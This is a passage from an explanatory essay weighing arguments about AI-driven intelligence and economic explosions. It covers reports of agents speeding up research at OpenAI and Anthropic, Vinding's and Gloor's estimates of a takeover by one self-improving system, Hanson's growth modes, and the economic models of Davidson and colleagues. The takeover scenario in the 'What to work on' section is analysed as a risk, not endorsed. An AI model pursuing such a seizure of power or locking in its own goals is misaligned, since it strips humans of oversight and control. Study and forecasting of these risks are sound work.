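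By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its human researchers put in. Over the preceding six months, though, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit.

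In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that in October agents working unaided completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were very uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The success rate doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with Vinding's expectation of gradual change, but his bottleneck argument predicts the unevenness.

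METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

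Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Vinding's claim that other bottlenecks would soon emerge, though limits such as energy and chip production may take longer than a year to slow progress.

A feedback loop with diminishing gains could double the pace once and then level off, so a single doubling is not yet an explosion. The important question is whether the pace will double again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away.

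Naam (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI can do with 80 percent reliability. An extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times his estimate for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Both findings could be correct, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Naam is interested in messy ones. A lab needs both kinds of work, so the messy tasks could still hold it back.

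Naam could make this comparison because OpenAI publishes detailed data on how its staff use AI, and Google has started to do the same. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures of the same quality. His estimates may therefore not apply to Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

None of this shows that one lab is leaving the others behind. OpenAI also believes agents are speeding up its research, so Anthropic is not the only company where AI helps improve AI. But outsiders could easily miss a lead that a company keeps secret.

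Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use what it has learned. This fits Hanson's view that improvements spread, and goes against Yudkowsky's doubt that one project could gain much by borrowing from another. But Anthropic is also trying to stop the spread, much like Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool.

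Whether secrecy is enough depends on which inputs the loop needs. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between a loop that runs on software improvements alone, one that also needs better chips, and one that needs the whole industrial base. If the loop needs only software, the owners of AI chips and algorithms would hold most of the power. If it also needs factories and energy, many more companies and countries would share in it. Vinding's argument against a local takeoff is therefore strongest if he is right about physical bottlenecks, and much weaker if AI can improve a great deal through better software on existing chips.

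### What to work on

Vinding judges that Gloor's arguments don't make a takeover by one system likelier than about one in a thousand. He didn't calculate that figure, but he illustrates his view by dividing Gloor's scenario into eight steps and multiplying the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. With values of 93 to 99 percent, which he attributes to Gloor, the result is about 77 percent. With values closer to his own, it is about 0.000004 percent. If every step gets 75 percent, the result is 10 percent, which Vinding thinks is still too low for the scenario to dominate all others.

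He says the numbers are only illustrative, and they are fragile. Almost any prediction looks unlikely if you divide it into enough uncertain steps. His low values also stem from his doubt that one system could grow much faster than everything around it. If he is wrong about that, several of the eight values are too low.

Vinding concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should favour work that helps in many possible futures. He recommends promoting concern for suffering and getting people to care about a wider range of beings. He argues that religions and political ideologies have shaped history about as much as new technologies have, and that changing people's ideas may be the best way to influence how they use technology. Even if no AI seized power, humans who colonised space with advanced tools could cause enormous suffering.

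Tomasik concludes that if a few developers will determine what happens, altruists should try to influence those developers. But if society as a whole will shape AI, he thinks government, social dynamics and people without technical training matter much more.

Gloor's case for focusing on AI doesn't require this scenario to be likely. He argues that a superintelligence could preserve its goals for millions or even billions of years, longer than any constitution has lasted, so people who influence those goals would have far more impact than they could have in any other way. Work that matters only in a one-in-a-thousand scenario, but does a thousand times as much good there, has the same expected value as work that is certain to matter. Vinding replies that competition could change an AI's values too. He adds that less extreme outcomes may be so much more likely, and so much easier to influence,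 that they matter more in total.

Another reason to give fast scenarios extra weight is that people could correct some of their mistakes during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Even someone who shares Vinding's doubts therefore has a reason to do some of the work early. Vinding himself finds it plausible that Gloor's scenario deserves "some priority, even significant priority", and objects only to placing it above everything else.

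## Could the whole economy explode?

Vinding and Hanson both think a local takeoff is unlikely. But Hanson expects the world economy to enter a new era in which it doubles within months, while Vinding expects growth to stay near today's rate or keep slowing.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson argued that human economic history consists of three eras, or modes, each with a fairly steady growth rate. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The two transitions sped growth up by factors of about 250 and 70. If a third transition sped it up by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson thinks the most likely cause is software that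 can replace human workers, because companies could then manufacture workers as fast as they needed them.

This pattern has only two transitions, and Hanson himself wrote that it "weakly suggests" a new mode. Vinding answers with estimates from the same source, the economic historian Brad DeLong. The world economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and about three times again between 1960 and the early 2020s. Vinding says that at every earlier point in DeLong's figures, the economy was growing faster after three doublings than before them. After the three doublings since 1960, it is growing more slowly, which he takes as weak evidence that the growth rate has already peaked.

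The slowdown is compatible with Hanson's theory. In his account, each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings, before the next one began, so three slow doublings can occur within one mode. They are harder to reconcile with models in which growth accelerates smoothly, such as one by the researcher David Roodman, which predicted faster growth in recent decades than the world has had. As a warning, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a well-known 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

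### Vinding's two models

In his 2022 essay, Vinding describes two simple models at opposite ends of a spectrum. In Model 1, the cognitive abilities of individual people are by far the main bottleneck to technological progress. Machines surpass the abilities that matter most, perhaps within months or weeks, and the economy then starts doubling every few months or faster. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many. Machines overtake people over decades or even centuries, and technological progress roughly follows its existing trend.

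Vinding thinks history looks more like Model 2. Some groups of people more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average, so bigger brains can't explain the growth since then. By 1950 machines were indispensable to progress. He argues that if combustion engines had vanished that year, the economy would have shrunk and could not have grown again until people reinvented them.

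As in his critique of Gloor, Vinding points out that growth has slowed while computers have taken over more and more of the calculation, whereas Model 1 implies that growth should have sped up. He concedes that a few skills, such as planning or writing code, might matter far more than calculation, but he doubts it because better planning would not do much for the machines that make the hardware.

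Vinding places Hanson between the two models, since Hanson's view combines the widely shared progress of Model 2 with the explosive growth of Model 1. Vinding doesn't find slow growth reassuring, and points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply* that bad values could also become permanently locked in while growth is slow.

### Signs of a slowdown

The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Slower population growth explains part of the slowdown, and Vinding thinks a fall in innovations per person explains another part. Like the economist Robert Gordon, he argues that many of the great innovations made between 1870 and 1970 can happen only once. For example, signals already cross the Earth at close to the speed of light, so they can't get much faster.

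Progress in computer hardware had slowed too. When Vinding wrote, the fastest supercomputer was about ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied. Processor speeds, storage costs and energy efficiency were also improving more slowly than before.

Vinding's third piece of evidence is that some machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors, pumps and power lines are often about 90 percent efficient, so perfecting them would raise their output by only 11 percent. One reader called these examples cherry-picked. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is about 1 percent efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food. Vinding replied that he had not meant his examples to be representative.

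The economy could keep growing even if its machines were perfectly efficient, because people could build more of them. Vinding replies that growth through quantity alone becomes more expensive once efficiency stops improving. He considers each of these trends weak evidence and finds them persuasive only in combination.

### What counts as an explosion

Vinding thinks there is a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year. People often call much slower growth an explosion too, so it helps to convert doubling times to annual growth rates. An economy that doubles every *T* years has an annual growth rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

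| Annual growth | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | World economy in the 2010s |
| 30% | 2 years 8 months | Tom Davidson's threshold |
| 100% | 1 year | Vinding's threshold |
| 6,300% | 2 months | Within the range Hanson's pattern implies |

Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, wrote a 2021 report called *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He estimated a more than 10 percent chance that the economy would grow by over 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. He also estimated at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 it would be doubling only about every 50 years.

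Davidson and Vinding could both be right. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, it would be ten times larger in under nine years. That would transform almost everyone's life, but it still would not be the growth explosion that Vinding doubts.

### The exchange under the essay

The most detailed criticism of the essay came from a commenter who accepted nearly all of Model 2. The commenter agreed that cognitive ability may be a modest part of the ability to achieve goals, that growth has many bottlenecks, and that machines will probably overtake people without one big jump. But the commenter argued that growth could still explode, because of a feedback loop that operated for most of history. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can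 spend its income on more AI workers, which can produce more ideas and more income.

Vinding called this by far the most plausible way for growth to explode. His main objection was that it would also require an explosion in hardware and energy production, and both were slowing. The commenter replied that chips wouldn't have to get much better, because companies could build many more mines and chip factories, and AI software could become more efficient. It takes about 20 years to raise and train a human worker, but it might take only days to make a skilled robot.

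Vinding noted that the number of robots in use was growing by only about 12 percent a year. If innovation per worker kept falling, even an economy run by robots might not grow faster than that. The commenter thought this was like forecasting the spread of fusion power from the number of fusion plants today. Once a new technology becomes better than the old one, people switch to it, so its earlier growth rate is little help in predicting how fast it will spread. Vinding answered that industrial robots already do a lot of useful work and overtake people one task at a time, so he expected no sudden switch.

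Research on robot production supports the commenter on this point. Growth of 12 percent a year means doubling every six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* suggests that production of established robot types could double every 10 to 16 months if demand surged as it did in cases such as the mobilisation for the Second World War. *The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, provided that AI did all the cognitive work. That is right at Vinding's threshold for a growth explosion, although the rest of the economy would have to grow as fast. Hanson's doubling within months would require something faster still.

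Both sides made concessions. The commenter accepted that falling growth rates are significant evidence for Vinding's view, and called the decline in innovations per person the strongest challenge to the feedback loop. The commenter also agreed that building more hardware would not be enough without new ideas. Vinding accepted that Model 2 does not rule out much faster growth and that machines will eventually match people at the tasks that matter for growth, and said he had never meant to deny that the economy has a lot of room to grow. They did not settle whether machines will take over gradually enough for growth to stay close to its trend.

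### What economic models add

The philosopher Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating while AI became hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and that nobody has given strong enough evidence for this. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive. Thorstad was not answering Vinding or Hanson, and he says weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration.

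The figure for chips is less discouraging than it sounds. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose eighteen-fold, or only about 14 percent per doubling. If chips could do the research themselves, each doubling would add far more research effort than the next one required. This is a best case, because real chip research also needs laboratories and factories.

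Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), also find that hardware matters most. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. Their column summarises a working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They use "explosive" in a mathematical sense, to mean that growth accelerates without limit because each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In their simplest model, this happens once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research.

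The threshold is so low because the model assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Suppose, for example, that AI does 13 percent of the tasks, and AI work grows a thousandfold while human work stays the same. Under the model's Cobb-Douglas assumption, output is proportional to (AI work)^0.13, so it grows about 2.5-fold, and more AI work would raise it further. But if workers have to finish the tasks one after another, as in the earlier calculation about research projects, output can never rise by more than about 15 percent.

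Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter and would make growth trail off, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the effect. In the toy example, the limit on output rises from 1.15 times its original level to 2 times when AI does half the tasks, and to 10 times when it does 90 percent. The timing is also very uncertain. Just above the threshold, growth might take many decades to run away. In one rough calculation that ignores bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years.

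History gives Vinding some support. In 1900, farming employed far more than 13 percent of workers in most countries. Machines have since taken over most of that work in rich countries, and economic growth did not explode. But these machines did not do research, so they could not complete the feedback loop in which more output leads to more ideas, which in turn raise output.

A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* points out that a bottleneck economists have overlooked might slow growth more than they expect, but it might also have been holding the economy back all along. If AI removes it, growth could be faster than their models predict. This possibility should worry anyone who relies on a list of bottlenecks.

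Physical delays rule out infinite growth but not a fast takeoff, and they also affect the shape of growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, while replacing the most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. He thinks AI could shorten many of these delays considerably. One path he finds plausible starts with steady growth at a human pace, speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into steady growth at a much faster pace, and then levels off. Ord is describing AI capabilities, but the first three stages look a lot like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes. If the economy followed the same path, Vinding would be right that physical bottlenecks limit growth, but there could still be a growth explosion.

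One speaker in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* was "quite unsure" that even a cheap AI system as good as people at everything would push economic growth above 30 percent a year.

### How Vinding's forecasts have fared

In March 2023 Vinding added an appendix to his essay, suggesting that AI's rate of growth might be at its peak or already past it. He gave three reasons to expect slower progress within a few years: computing power was becoming too expensive, memory was not keeping up with processors, and developers were running out of good text to train on. For the first, he cited a 2022 projection by the researchers Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that if the largest training runs kept growing as they had since 2012, a single run would cost more than the output of the US economy by about 2026.

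He was right that growth in computing power would slow. Epoch AI's "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* also expected the growth of AI computing to slow because data centres take so long to build, which is the kind of physical bottleneck Vinding has in mind.

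But he was wrong about what AI would be able to do. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before also goes against the slowdown Vinding expected.

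Developers largely worked around the limits he had listed. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Developers also came to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This needs much less human-written text. Under Model 2, machines would take decades or even centuries to overtake people at the most important tasks, which now looks much too slow, at least for work done on computers.

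Vinding's forecasts about economic growth have done better. In the same appendix he gave less than a 10 percent chance that the US or world economy would more than double by 2027, and neither has come close. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 projected world growth of 3.2 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026.

This was an easy test to pass, since neither Hanson's pattern nor Davidson's 2021 report implied an explosion by 2026. AI companies are also still too small to affect world output much. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than a thousandth of the total. A harder test will come once AI does a large share of the world's office work and research. If the economy is still growing at 3 percent some years after that, Model 1 will be very hard to defend.
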